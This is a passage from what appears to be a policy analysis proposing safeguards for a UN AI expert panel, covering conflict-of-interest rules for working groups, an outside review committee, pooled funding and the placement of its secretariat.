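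Such a rule has to be fairly narrow. A working group has about six members on average, and a member with a conflict of interest may be the only one who understands the subject. It would be better to let that member answer colleagues' questions while someone else writes and checks the text. The Panel could also publish who belongs to which group. Four employees of large technology companies make up a tenth of the Panel, but three of them in the same group would make up about half of it.

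A committee to judge these cases should include some people from outside the Panel, since colleagues who meet every week may find it hard to tell one another to step aside. The committee would need a little money and staff time, which the Panel may not have.

Pooled funding would prevent a donor from paying only for the topics it likes. Tucker and colleagues contrast it with earmarked national donations, although among current donations only Spain's support for the Madrid meeting has been shown to be earmarked. The drawback is that donors often give more when they can point to a result. With only four contributors, a pool would also do little to reduce dependence on the largest one. Limiting each donor's share would help, if enough others were willing to give.

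Moving the secretariat from the Digital Office to ITU or UNESCO would replace one policy agenda with another, because both agencies have their own AI programmes and compete for the same donors. A new independent office would avoid this but would cost far more than governments have been willing to pay. A cheaper safeguard would be a written rule that UN officials may comment on a draft only in writing and that the Panel must publish their comments with the final report.
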